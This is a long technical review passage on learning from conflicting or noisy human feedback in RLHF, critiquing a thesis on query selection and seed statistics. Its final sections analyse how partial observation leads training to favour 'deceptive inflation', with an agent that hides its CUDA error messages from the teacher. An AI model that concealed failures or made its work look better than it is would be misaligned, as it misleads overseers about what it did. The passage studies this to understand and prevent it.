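The learner trained an ensemble of three reward models on 500 comparisons in Pendulum and Lunar Lander and 700 in Bipedal Walker. It chose queries either at random or by picking the pairs on which the three models' rewards varied most. An agent then learned from the finished reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Every combination of task, conflict level and selection rule ran with three random seeds.

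The teacher is imperfect even at 0% conflict. In Bipedal Walker, its settings correspond to a β of 0.56, so when two clips differ by two points, it prefers the worse one 25% of the time. In Lunar Lander, it also discounts later steps so that the first 14 of 97 steps carry half the weight, and a crash near the end of a clip hardly affects its answer.

### Returns with and without conflict

| Task and feedback | Random selection | Active selection |
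|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, no conflict | about −14,550 | about −11,500 |
| Lunar Lander, no conflict | −2,210 | −989 |
| Lunar Lander, after the decline under conflict | about −18,000 | about −30,000 |

These totals are large because Páez Franco fixed every episode at 3,500 steps. Episodes normally end early when the lander crashes or the robot falls, and a learner can infer something about the reward from the timing alone. With conflict, the Lunar Lander return per step falls from −0.6 to −5.1 for random selection and from −0.3 to −8.6 for active selection.

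Without conflict, active selection did better in both tasks, and in Pendulum its results also varied much less between runs. But neither rule produced a good pendulum agent. An agent that swings the pendulum up and balances it loses only a few hundred points, since the penalty is close to zero once the pendulum is upright. An agent loses about 9.9 points per step while the pendulum hangs straight down, so a score of −11,500 corresponds to leaving it there for a third of the episode. Páez Franco calls the performance without conflict satisfactory and slightly below that of training on the true reward, which suggests that PPO had not mastered the task in this setting even with the true reward.

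Conflict of 25% significantly lowered returns in every case except Pendulum with active selection. There, the agent performed about as well as one trained with no conflict, although this finding rests on three runs per condition. At 40% and above, returns fell sharply in all three tasks under both selection rules.

Páez Franco concludes that even modest conflict damages RLHF, and that random selection works better than active selection under conflict in the more complex tasks. "Modest" is debatable, because the lowest level above zero was 25%, more than twice the error rate of B-Pref's mistaken teacher. Páez Franco describes 40% and 50% as common rates of disagreement, and cites language model projects in which people disagreed on 27% to 37% of comparisons. But two teachers who each reverse a quarter of their answers at random disagree on 37.5% of pairs, so the 25% level matches the most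 divided of those projects. At 40%, the two teachers would disagree on 48% of pairs, almost as often as if both were guessing.

### What reversed answers teach

Each reversal in the experiment is independent of the others, so the same pair of clips can get opposite answers from one query to the next, and nothing about the clips or the teacher predicts which answer it gets. No simulated person consistently wants a gentle landing while another wants to save fuel. B-Pref's mistaken teacher makes the same kind of random error at lower rates, so the experiment provides little evidence about people with stable, different views.

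The next table shows what the learner receives at each level. The second column is for a pair on which the teacher would prefer segment A 90% of the time if it never reversed an answer. The third column applies the usual calculation for flipped labels to a budget of 500 comparisons.

| Answers reversed | Chance that the teacher prefers A | Equivalent number of unreversed labels | Preferences the labels support |
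|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 500 | True |
| 25% | 70% | 125 | True |
| 40% | 58% | 20 | True |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | None |
| 75% | 30% | 125 | Opposite |
| 100% | 10% | 500 | Opposite |

Below 50% conflict, the average answer still favours the right segment, so enough labels would in principle reveal the true preferences. At 40% conflict, however, the learner's 500 answers carried only about as much information as 20 unreversed ones, and it had to fit three neural networks to them. Its collapse shows that there were too few labels for this training method, not that learning from such a teacher is impossible.

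Experiments with more labels support this reading. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, the simulated robot Walker learned from two reliable teachers and three who guessed, so roughly 30% of the labels on clear-cut pairs were wrong. It earned 263 points with 500 comparisons but came close to the best results with 3,000 to 5,000. It also tracked who gave each answer, which helped it discount the guessers. Li and colleagues found a gradual decline on the running task Cheetah when they used many more labels and RIME's filter. Returns fell from 652 with 10% of labels reversed to 555 with 20% and 309 with 40%.

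When a teacher reverses more than 50% of its answers, a low score on the true reward can be a sign of successful learning. A teacher who reverses every answer consistently favors the opposite of the true reward, so the better an agent learns from it, the lower the agent scores. The same applies at 75%, where the teacher is less consistent but still reverses most of its answers.

This weakens the case for random selection. In Bipedal Walker, Páez Franco found that random selection held up better at 75% conflict, but the same result would be expected if active selection had learned the reversed preferences more accurately. This explanation could also apply to the fall to −30,000 in Lunar Lander, if that occurred at 75% or 100% conflict. The variation between runs fits the explanation too. With active selection, results varied most at around 50% conflict, where the labels carry no information,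 and became consistent again at 100%.

Only the results at 25% and 40% conflict can show whether random or active selection works better with a teacher who is mostly right. The significance tests compare each conflict level only with the conflict-free agent under the same selection rule, so they don't show which rule works better.

### Chasing contradictory pairs

Active selection may still have done worse at the lower levels. A plausible reason, also suggested for DUO's result with the mistaken teacher, is that wrong labels make the reward models disagree, and active selection then makes further queries where they disagree. A few dozen queries wasted this way would matter in a budget of 500.

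A related problem occurs in ordinary classification. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) reports that selection by entropy favours the items that people find hardest to label correctly, so the learner gets more wrong labels than from a random sample. Something similar could happen in Bipedal Walker if the selection rule favours close pairs, because the teacher's answers on those pairs are less reliable. A teacher that reverses 25% of its answers is wrong on about 25% of clear-cut pairs but about 38% of pairs that differ by two points.

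There is also reason to doubt that this effect was large, because the reversals affect every pair at the same rate. Apart from the close calls, no group of pairs consistently draws conflicting answers. As long as conflict stays below 50%, asking again about a pair that received a wrong answer is more likely to produce a right answer than another wrong one, so repeated questions could correct some of the damage. Teachers with stable differences would pose a greater danger to active selection, because they would contradict one another on the same kinds of pair every time.

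Páez Franco did not test this explanation. A test would need to record which pairs each rule selected and how many answers were wrong. It would also need to measure how well the reward models predict the true preferences on new pairs, because the agent's final return reflects both reward model errors and PPO failures. If selecting pairs that draw contradictory feedback is the cause, filtering the candidates should help. *CLARIFY* (2025) proposes such a filter, which favours pairs whose segments are easy to tell apart and then picks the ones on which the reward models disagree most.

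### An experiment with teachers who want different things

Páez Franco acknowledges several limits. All the labels are synthetic, and the available hardware restricted the number of queries and the length of training. The thesis tests only one reinforcement learning algorithm, leaves many settings unexplored and omits the more demanding robotics tasks and Atari games common in this field. Páez Franco recommends human feedback and harder tasks for future work. Neither would by itself distinguish disagreement from error, but simulated teachers could if each had its own stable preferences.

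Lunar Lander would suit such an experiment. One teacher could care mostly about landing gently and another mostly about saving fuel, and each would apply the same priorities to every query. The total number of labels would stay fixed however many teachers there were, since otherwise a larger pool would also mean more data. Four pools would separate the possible causes of harm:

| Pool | Source of wrong or conflicting labels |
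|---|---|
| Teachers who all share a balanced reward | None, apart from close calls |
| The same teachers, reversing some answers at random | Random error |
| Teachers with different priorities that balance out overall | Stable disagreement |
| Teachers who all neglect fuel | Shared bias |

Comparing the second pool with the third would show whether disagreement harms learning more than random error does. For a fair comparison, teachers in both pools should contradict one another equally often. Each teacher's priorities can be drawn as an arrow, with the weight on gentleness along one axis and the weight on fuel along the other. If gentleness and fuel use vary independently and by the same amount across clips, and follow a normal distribution, the share of pairs on which two teachers disagree is the angle between their arrows divided by 180 degrees. Teachers who weight the two goals 83 to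 17 and 17 to 83 have arrows about 67 degrees apart, so they disagree on about 37% of pairs, almost as often as two teachers who each reverse a quarter of their answers.

The contradictions would then be equally common but distributed differently. Random reversals affect every kind of pair, whereas teachers with different priorities disagree only when one landing is gentler and the other is more economical. Active selection might concentrate on those pairs and learn little, because more answers would not resolve the disagreement.

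The experiment would test each pool with both random and active query selection, in each case training the reward model with and without labels showing which teacher gave each answer. Ten or more seeds per condition would be reasonable, given how much the Delft results vary. The experimenter should score each agent on every teacher's reward as well as on the balanced one, because an average can hide an agent that satisfies one teacher and ignores the other.

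### How much of this has been tried

Earlier studies that simulated several teachers often gave them all the same goal. In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023), the annotators are imperfect to different degrees, but they all judge by the same true reward. Studies from 2025 and 2026 are closer to the experiment described above, though none of those discussed here combines all of its parts.

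*LEMUR* has the most similar teachers. In its version of Lunar Lander, one teacher prefers precise, stable landings and the other prefers to save fuel. The other three tasks trade off speed against energy use, or a robot arm's progress against smooth movement. When a single reward model learned from both teachers' pooled answers, the agent made almost no progress in any of the four tasks. With the same number of queries, training a separate reward model for each teacher and six policies that struck different compromises between them gave results much closer to those from training on the teachers' true rewards. On Cheetah, this approach achieved more than 90% of the return from training on the true rewards, even when one teacher weighted the two goals 90 to 10 and the other 10 to 90.

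Contradictory labels cannot fully explain the pooled model's failure. The experiments also included an agent that avoided them by learning a separate reward model for each teacher and then maximising the average of the two, and it did not make progress either. The scoring also favours a set of policies, because each teacher's score comes from whichever of the six policies suits that teacher best, while a single agent has to serve both teachers.

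Training a separate reward model for each teacher is impractical when there are many teachers and each gives only a few labels. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* sorts users into groups. It assigns each user to the reward model that best fits that person's answers, retrains each model mainly on its own group, and repeats. With sparse and noisy labels, one policy per group worked better for the simulated users than either a single shared policy or a policy for each person. Pooling labels within each group averages out random errors while preserving differences in what people want across groups. The method learns from a fixed set of recordings, so it does not test query selection.

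Recording who gave each answer can also make labels from a consistently wrong teacher useful. When *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* replaced one of the three guessing teachers with one who tends to pick the worse option, the return with 500 comparisons rose from 263 to 533, because the learner could reverse the contrary teacher's answers. When a teacher in another test was contrary only some of the time, the learner gave its answers less weight instead of reversing them. But this works only if most of the teachers who aren't guessing are right. With one reliable teacher and three contrary ones, the learner learned the reversed reward in all 200 runs. It could not determine which side was correct, and if the teachers have different values, there may be no correct side.

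Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combined active query selection with a mixed pool of four simulated trainers, who judged single actions as right or wrong and were correct 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. The agent also received reward from the environment. It estimated each trainer's reliability as it learned, and requested feedback on the actions it was least certain were best.

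About 35% of the answers in this pool were wrong, a rate between two of the Delft levels, yet active selection matched or beat random selection in every task. The advantage was negligible in a simple taxi game and larger in mazes with only a few safe routes. In a simulation of insulin dosing for three virtual patients, active selection kept blood sugar in the healthy range 54%, 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50%, 70% and 80% for random selection. These results are evidence against Páez Franco's suggestion that active selection suits simple tasks and random selection suits complex ones.

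The reliability estimates probably account for much of the difference. If a learner ignores who answered, a label from a pool that is right 65% of the time is worth about 9% of a clean one. If it knows each trainer's reliability, the average label is worth about 30%, partly because the learner can get information from a trainer who is wrong 70% of the time by reversing the answers. All four trainers had the same goal, so this result is about varying reliability.

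Better measures of uncertainty could also help active selection. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) choose queries by sampling many plausible reward models, which their method does with little computation. One of their selection rules, information gain, takes the entropy of the models' average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of their individual predictions. The gain is zero when every model predicts that both options in a pair are equally likely to be preferred, so the rule avoids those pairs.

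In simulated control tasks, the method was at least as query-efficient as four other ways of estimating uncertainty. But information gain scores a toss-up as uninformative only when all the models predict a toss-up, and each model is fitted as if a single reward explained all the answers. When annotators want different things, the models' estimates of that reward may keep differing, and the rule would count this as uncertainty that another answer could resolve.

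## Telling a real difference between trained agents from chance

Most of the experiments described so far used between three and ten training runs per condition, and agents trained in the same way can differ a great deal from run to run. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared an algorithm with itself on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, using two groups of five seeds. One group did visibly better, and a standard test gave a p-value of 0.031, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time if two methods were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so they would have taken this difference as evidence that one algorithm was better.

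### Why the training run is the unit

The random seed determines the network's initial weights, the agent's exploratory actions and often the starting positions in the task. Small differences grow because the agent generates its own training data. One agent finds a useful movement by chance early on and practises it, while another settles into a habit that earns little reward. Learning from comparisons adds more randomness, because runs also differ in which pairs the teacher judges and which answers are wrong.

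Language models vary in the same way. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one model 16 times on mathematics problems with rewards assigned at random. Accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by only 4.5 points on average, but the best run ended at 80%.

Testing a trained agent on more episodes gives a better measurement of that agent, but no information about what another seed would have produced. With n runs and m test episodes per run, the variance of a group's average score is

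σ²(run)/n + σ²(episode)/(n·m)

Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points both between training runs and between test episodes within a run. Three runs with 10 test episodes each give a standard error of 6.1 points. Raising the episodes to 1,000 per run only lowers it to 5.8, while using six runs with 10 episodes each lowers it to 4.3.

The number of seeds needed depends on what the experimenter measures. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained 60 agents on a small grid-world task and tested each one repeatedly to separate the sources of variation. About ten seeds, each used for both methods, were enough to detect a 10-point gap in final success. A yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task would have needed about a hundred seeds, because 76% of the variation in that verdict came from the randomness of the test episodes.

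### A permutation test on six runs

Suppose method A scores 70, 80 and 90 in three runs, and method B scores 50, 60 and 75. A's average is 18.3 points higher. If the methods were equally good, the labels "A" and "B" would be arbitrary, and any other division of the six scores into two groups of three would have been just as likely. A permutation test calculates the difference for every division and counts how many are at least as large as the real one. Here are the most extreme of the 20 divisions:

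| Scores labelled A | Scores labelled B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 75, 80, 90 | 50, 60, 70 | 21.7 |
| 70, 80, 90 (actual result) | 50, 60, 75 | 18.3 |
| 70, 75, 90 | 50, 60, 80 | 15.0 |
| 14 other divisions | | 11.7 to −11.7 |
| 50, 60, 80 | 70, 75, 90 | −15.0 |
| 50, 60, 75 | 70, 80, 90 | −18.3 |
| 50, 60, 70 | 75, 80, 90 | −21.7 |

A leads by at least 18.3 points in two of the 20 divisions, so the one-sided p-value is 0.1. A two-sided test also counts the two divisions in which B leads by at least that much, so its p-value is 0.2.

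If all three of A's runs had beaten all three of B's, only two of the 20 ways to divide the six runs into equal groups would have given a difference that extreme, one in each direction, so the two-sided p-value would have been 0.1. With three runs per group, this test can't give a lower p-value, however large the gap.

| Runs per group | Possible divisions | Lowest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
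| 3 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |
| 7 | 3,432 | 0.0006 |

### What the Delft tests shuffled

Páez Franco used permutation tests with a threshold of 0.005 to compare agents trained with and without conflicting feedback. Each condition had three runs, so a test on runs could not have given a p-value below 0.1, or 0.05 if it was one-sided. However, the reported p-value was 0.0001 in every comparison except one.

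The thesis says the tests compare rewards from the final 20 episodes. Forty values can be split into two groups of 20 in about 138 billion ways, too many to check, so software tries a random sample of them. By default, the *permutation_test* function in SciPy, a standard scientific programming library, tries 9,999 splits and adds one to both the count of extreme results and the total. Its lowest possible one-sided p-value is therefore 1/10,000, the same as the figure in the thesis. The test function in imitation, the library Páez Franco used for the experiments, calls SciPy's function with these defaults.

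So the tests almost certainly shuffled late evaluation rewards instead of runs. Whether these rewards were from single episodes or were the ten-episode averages that Páez Franco recorded during training, they came from the same three runs per condition, and successive values came from nearly the same policy. A low p-value then means that these particular agents would probably differ again if retested. The thesis cites the imitation library's tutorial *Reliably compare algorithm performance*, which warns that such a result holds only for "these specific trained models" and recommends testing the average returns of several independent runs.

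As an invented example, suppose two equally good conditions have three runs each, runs vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each late evaluation of a three-run average adds independent noise of 3 points. The choice of seeds alone will typically separate the two averages by about 8 points. A test on 20 evaluations per condition does not account for this variation, so its standard error is only about 1 point. The test would give a significant difference at the 0.005 level in roughly three-quarters of such experiments.

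The problem is worst for methods whose returns barely vary late in training. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports how much the return of a single run varied over its last 20 checkpoints. The typical standard deviation was 5 to 21 points for two versions of a standard deep learning method, but at most 0.6 for the paper's own method. If a test used that 0.6 as its measure of chance variation, almost any gap between two runs would look significant.

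The thesis's main finding, a sharp fall in returns at 40% conflict, does not depend on these p-values. If conflict had no effect, returns would fall in all six combinations of task and selection rule by chance in one of 64 experiments, and this calculation ignores how large the falls were. The finer comparisons have much less support.

### When a test finds nothing, and when there are many tests

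The one exception was Pendulum with active selection, where comparing 25% conflict with none gave a p-value of 0.476. A high p-value does not show that two conditions are equivalent, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference.

In their 2018 guide, Colas and colleagues compared two ways of making an agent explore. With five runs each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905 (p = 0.1). With ten runs each, they were 3,690 and 5,323 (p = 0.0037). They estimated that the five-run comparison had a 51% chance of missing a real difference of the size they observed.

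To show that 25% conflict is harmless, an experimenter would first have to decide how large a loss would matter, say 10% of the return. The confidence interval, which is the range of differences compatible with the data, would then have to exclude any loss of that size or more. An interval from a 40% loss to a 40% gain would also give a nonsignificant p-value, but it would be compatible with a large effect in either direction.

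The thesis also made 30 comparisons, covering five levels of conflict in three tasks under two selection rules. If none of the differences were real and the tests were independent, a p-value threshold of 0.05 would produce at least one false positive 79% of the time. The stricter threshold of 0.005 reduces this to 14%. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable overall error rate by the number of tests, so a 5% rate across 30 tests requires a p-value below 0.0017 in each. Holm's method is less strict but controls the overall error rate equally well. It compares the lowest p-value with 0.05/30, the next with 0.05/29 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

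The reported p-values of 0.0001 would remain significant after either correction, so multiple testing is a smaller problem for the thesis than the choice of unit of analysis. But a two-sided permutation test on runs would need at least seven runs per group to reach a p-value of 0.0017.

### Testing whether one selection rule copes better

In Pendulum, only random selection showed a significant fall at 25% conflict. This does not establish that active selection is more robust to conflict, because one test can reach significance and the other miss it even when the two effects are almost the same size. The claim needs a test of the interaction, which is the difference between the two falls.

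In Lunar Lander, conflict lowered the average return by about 15,800 points with random selection and about 29,000 with active selection. The interaction is the difference between these two losses, about 13,200 points.

This estimate combines four averages, so it is less certain than a comparison of two. If the runs in every condition have a standard deviation of σ, three runs per condition give the estimate a standard error of σ·√(4/3), or 1.15σ. To be significant at the 5% level in a t-test, the estimate must be at least 2.3 times its standard error, which requires σ to be below about 5,000 points. The thesis plots the spread between runs but doesn't give a figure for it, so the extra loss with active selection could be real or due to chance. Even a significant result would be hard to interpret if the low scores came from conflict above 50%, where the labels favour the wrong behaviour.

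An exact test is possible if the experimenter uses the same seeds in all four conditions. Here are invented losses for six seeds:

| Seed | Loss with random selection | Loss with active selection | Extra loss with active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 28 | 10 |
| 2 | 14 | 22 | 8 |
| 3 | 23 | 19 | −4 |
| 4 | 15 | 27 | 12 |
| 5 | 16 | 22 | 6 |
| 6 | 17 | 21 | 4 |
| Average | 17.2 | 23.2 | 6.0 |

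If conflict harmed agents equally under both rules, each number in the last column would be as likely to be negative as positive. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign the signs. Three of them give an average of at least 6.0 and three give −6.0 or lower, so the p-value is 6/64, or 0.094. Tested separately, the losses under the two rules are both significant, each with a p-value of 2/64, or 0.031. The experiment therefore shows that conflict harms agents under both rules, but not which rule reduces the harm more. With three seeds, the smallest possible p-value would be 0.25.

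*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) recommends using the same seeds in each condition because random effects shared by both conditions cancel out when their results are subtracted. Pairing helps less as the paired runs become less similar, and two agents that start with the same weights but ask different questions may soon have little in common.

### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

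A few unusual runs can dominate an average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer et al., 2021) recommends using the interquartile mean instead, which averages only the middle half of the scores. If eight runs score 10, 62, 65, 68, 70, 71, 74 and 98, the ordinary mean is 64.8 and the interquartile mean is 68.5.

They also recommend reporting a bootstrap confidence interval. The procedure draws eight scores at random from the original eight, allowing repeats, and calculates the interquartile mean of the new set. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For several tasks, a stratified bootstrap resamples the runs within each task and then pools them.

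Agarwal and colleagues tested this on 26 Atari games, with 100 runs of each of five algorithms. Stratified bootstrap intervals were reliable with as few as ten runs per game, but too narrow with three. But in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) advise against bootstrap tests with fewer than 50 runs. Much of this disagreement probably comes from the number of tasks. Ten runs on 26 games provide 260 scores to resample, while Colas and colleagues compared algorithms on one task at a time. With three runs on a single task, one resample in nine repeats the same score three times, and none can contain a run worse than the worst one observed.

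Agarwal and colleagues reanalysed published results from the DeepMind Control Suite, the source of B-Pref's walking tasks, and found that most algorithms did not consistently rank above those they were supposed to improve on. Lee and colleagues followed Agarwal and colleagues' recommendations for B-Pref, reporting interquartile means with 95% intervals and adding ordinary means and medians in a supplement.

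Those additional figures are important when teachers are unreliable. If wrong labels cause two agents in ten to fail completely, the interquartile mean may hardly change, but a plot of every run's score would show those failures.

### How many runs an experiment needs

How easily a test can tell a real difference between trained agents from chance depends on the size of the difference relative to the spread between runs. In their 2019 guide, Colas and colleagues simulated experiments to find how often Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, detects a real difference at the 5% level. The columns give the size of the difference, measured in standard deviations.

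| Runs per group | Half a standard deviation | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 86% | over 99% |

An 80% chance of detecting a difference between two methods requires about 16/d² runs per method, where d is the difference between their averages in standard deviations. For example, Hu and colleagues ran each method five times on Quadruped, and their averages for QPA and PEBBLE differ by about 0.6 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 45 runs per method.

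A small pilot can also underestimate the spread and so suggest too few runs. In a case Colas and colleagues describe, each group needed 17 runs, but an unlucky pilot of five would have suggested seven.

Recent guidance mostly agrees that three runs are too few. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed an anecdote. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, used 20 seeds on each of eight tasks to measure how quickly confidence intervals narrow as seeds are added. The interval was about ±90% of the average score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20 because the first three runs happened to score similarly. A narrow interval from three runs is therefore weak evidence that the average is reliable.

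According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, a single seed can be enough only for measuring a quantity whose variation is small and measurable within one run. Showing that a training method improves performance or is stable requires more seeds.

### What to report

A study can fit in more runs per condition without more computing by testing fewer conditions. The Delft project spread 108 runs over 36 conditions. It could instead have used one task and four conditions, with 27 runs each, by testing random and active selection at 0% and 25% conflict. That design would have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only slightly larger than the standard deviation between runs.

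A report of such an experiment should include the number of independent runs in each condition, how many failed, what each score averages over, when in training the evaluations took place, and which units the test shuffled. If several evaluations come from one run, the experimenter should average them before testing. The experimenter should also fix the main comparison, the threshold and the correction for multiple tests before training starts, as Reveron-Fonseca did. For a claim about query selection under conflict, the main comparison is the interaction, and the report should give its size and a confidence interval. Publishing every run's score lets readers check the analysis and combine the results with those of later experiments.

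## Teachers who see only part of what happens

More labels can average out a teacher's slips, but they don't help when the teacher cannot see something that matters. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. The people judging it on video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. When all the teachers have the same restricted view, their labels share a bias, and an agent trained on those labels can learn to exploit it.

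A teacher who sees only part of what happens has to guess the rest, and a sensible guess can still be wrong. B-Pref's short-sighted teacher, by contrast, receives the whole clip. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes partial observation from misprediction, where people misjudge the later consequences of an interaction.

### What the learner fits when the teacher guesses

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) turned this guessing into a mathematical model. Let s be everything that happened, G(s) its true return, and O(s) what the teacher observes. Several different histories can look the same. After observing o, the teacher gives each possible history s a probability B(s | o), and values the observation at the expected return:

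V(o) = Σ B(s | o)·G(s), summed over all histories s

The teacher then compares two observations using the Bradley-Terry model, with V in place of the true return.

A standard learner assumes the teacher saw everything. If it gets unlimited answers and the history fully determines the observations, it learns G_obs(s) = V(O(s)), which measures how good a history looks to the teacher. Training then maximises J_obs, the policy's average G_obs, when it should maximise J, the average true return.

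The gap between the two can go either way. A history's overestimation error is E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G), and its underestimation error is E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two failures relative to a reference policy, here the truly optimal one:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy looks better than the reference policy, and the teacher overestimates it more.
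- **Overjustification:** the teacher underestimates the policy less than the reference policy, but its true return is lower.

Deceptive inflation can occur without an intention to deceive. Overjustification is like a student spending a whole meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step.

The main theorem is that these are the only ways to go wrong in this setting. Let π* be a truly optimal policy that does not look optimal, and let π_obs be a policy that looks optimal but is not. Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*. For any policy, J_obs − J equals the average overestimation error E⁺ minus the average underestimation error E⁻. Since π_obs looks better than π* but is worse, this difference must be larger for π_obs, so its average overestimation error is higher, its average underestimation error is lower,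 or both. Lang and colleagues extend the argument to DPO, so removing the separate reward model does not remove the problem.

### An agent that can hide its error messages

In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. The teacher sees only a log. The agent's return is 1 if it stops after the drivers, 11 if it also installs CUDA successfully, and −4 if the CUDA installation fails. The agent can also run the CUDA installation with error messages switched off. A failure hidden this way has a return of −5, because the teacher dislikes concealment, but it leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers.

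The teacher who reads this quiet log has to estimate the probability h of a hidden failure. Given that estimate, the expected return is (1 − h)·1 + h·(−5) = 1 − 6h. The table compares true and apparent returns for two probabilities of success and two values of h.

| Case | Stop after drivers | Try CUDA, log errors | Try CUDA, hide errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of success, true return | 1 | **3.5** | 3 |
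| As it looks when h = 50% | −2 | 3.5 | **4.5** |
| 10% chance of success, true return | **1** | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| As it looks when h = 90% | −4.4 | **−2.5** | −2.9 |

In the first case, training selects the agent that hides its errors. The teacher overestimates this agent by 1.5 points on average, which is deceptive inflation. Training selects this agent whenever h is below 5/6, because a log with no error message then looks better to the teacher than one that shows a failure.

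Greater suspicion corrects the first case but not the second. When CUDA will probably fail, the agent should stop after the drivers, but a suspicious teacher takes the quiet log as a sign of concealment. Training therefore selects an agent that tries CUDA anyway and logs the error to avoid looking dishonest. This behavior, called overjustification, lowers true return by 3.5 points. If the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion leads to the right policy. When a hidden attempt fails, it leaves the same quiet log as stopping, and occasionally it produces a visible success, so it always looks better to the teacher than stopping.

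Lang and colleagues checked the predictions by training reward models on a simulated teacher's choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of possible histories. The learned policy switched between hiding and logging errors exactly where the formula predicted. This confirms the mathematics but is not evidence about how people read logs. The model also keeps the teacher's beliefs fixed while the agent changes, whereas a real teacher might discover that quiet logs usually mean failure. Lang and colleagues show that there would be no gap between J_obs and J if the teacher reasoned perfectly and knew the agent's exact policy.

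### When the teacher's beliefs are known

A learner that knew the teacher's beliefs could correct for them. It would look for a return function G whose values V(o) explain the teacher's answers. Sometimes several functions explain the answers equally well, even with unlimited data.

Suppose two candidate return functions differ by D. Apart from a constant, which does not affect the best policy, they produce identical answers if D meets two conditions. It must average to zero under the teacher's beliefs for every observation, and it must be possible to write D as a sum of rewards for individual states. In symbols, the ambiguity is

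ker B ∩ im Γ

where B is the table of the teacher's beliefs and Γ turns rewards for states into returns for histories. The learner can identify the true return function, up to a constant, only if this set contains nothing but zero.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. If the teacher considers both cases equally likely, the learner can infer from the answers only that the two kinds of success are worth 11 on average. Both true returns are 11, but returns of 21 for success with error messages switched off and 1 for success with normal logging would fit the answers equally well. An agent trained on the 21 and 1 values would hide its errors, even though the learner had modelled the teacher perfectly.

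A similar example leaves the learner with no such ambiguity. The agent installs Python and may then add NumPy, a mathematics library whose installer logs only failures. A log that mentions only Python can mean that the agent stopped there or that NumPy installed silently. The learner can resolve this uncertainty using logs that the teacher can read without guessing. Comparing an agent that stops immediately with one whose first command fails shows how much worse an error is than stopping. Adding that difference to the return for "Python, then an error" gives the return for "Python, then stop". The learner can then work out what return a silent NumPy installation must have to explain the teacher's opinion of the log that mentions only Python.

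Lang and colleagues tested a belief-aware learner in four settings, two for each example, where the standard learner chose a wrong policy. The belief-aware learner found the best policy in all but one of the CUDA settings. They attribute its success in the other CUDA setting to luck, because the ambiguity remained. Timing can also help. In another of their examples, two hidden states look identical but tend to last for different lengths of time, and the learner can use the delays to value them separately.

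If there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small mistakes about the teacher's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred return. But nobody can write down a real person's beliefs about every possible history. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs about features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or contains a security flaw. The ambiguity disappears if adding and subtracting the features the teacher perceives in the examples can reproduce those of every possible behaviour. The learner still has to know which features the teacher perceives, and Lang and Forré's proposal to estimate this with large AI models is untested.

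### Adding a teacher with the same view or a different one

Lang and colleagues consider a single teacher, but their model can also be used to work out what a second one could add. The following example is invented, and its conclusions are deduced from the model, not from experiments. A robot has to clear dirty dishes from a table. Its two teachers want the same thing and both have β = 1, but one can see only the table and the other only the sink.

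| Where the dishes end up | True return | Rival candidate | View of the table | View of the sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the dishwasher | 3 | 1 | Clear | Empty |
| In the sink | 1 | 3 | Clear | Full |
| Still on the table | 0 | 0 | Dirty | Empty |

The teacher at the table thinks that a clear table is equally likely to mean the dishes are in the dishwasher or the sink. A clear table is therefore worth 2 to this teacher under both the true returns and the rival candidate, so either way the teacher prefers it to a dirty one 88% of the time. Asking a thousand teachers with the same view and beliefs would let the learner estimate the 88% more precisely, but the learner still could not tell whether the dishes belong in the dishwasher or the sink.

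The teacher at the sink thinks that an empty sink means the dishwasher 20% of the time and the table 80% of the time. Under the true returns, an empty sink is worth 0.6 and a full one 1, so this teacher prefers the full sink 60% of the time. Under the rival candidate, the values are 0.2 and 3, and the figure would be 94%. A few dozen answers would be enough to tell these apart. If D is the value of the dishwasher and S that of the sink, with the table fixed at 0, the two teachers' answers give

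(D + S)/2 = 2 and S − 0.2·D = 0.4

The only solution is D = 3 and S = 1, so the learner can work out the value of using the dishwasher even though neither teacher can see inside it.

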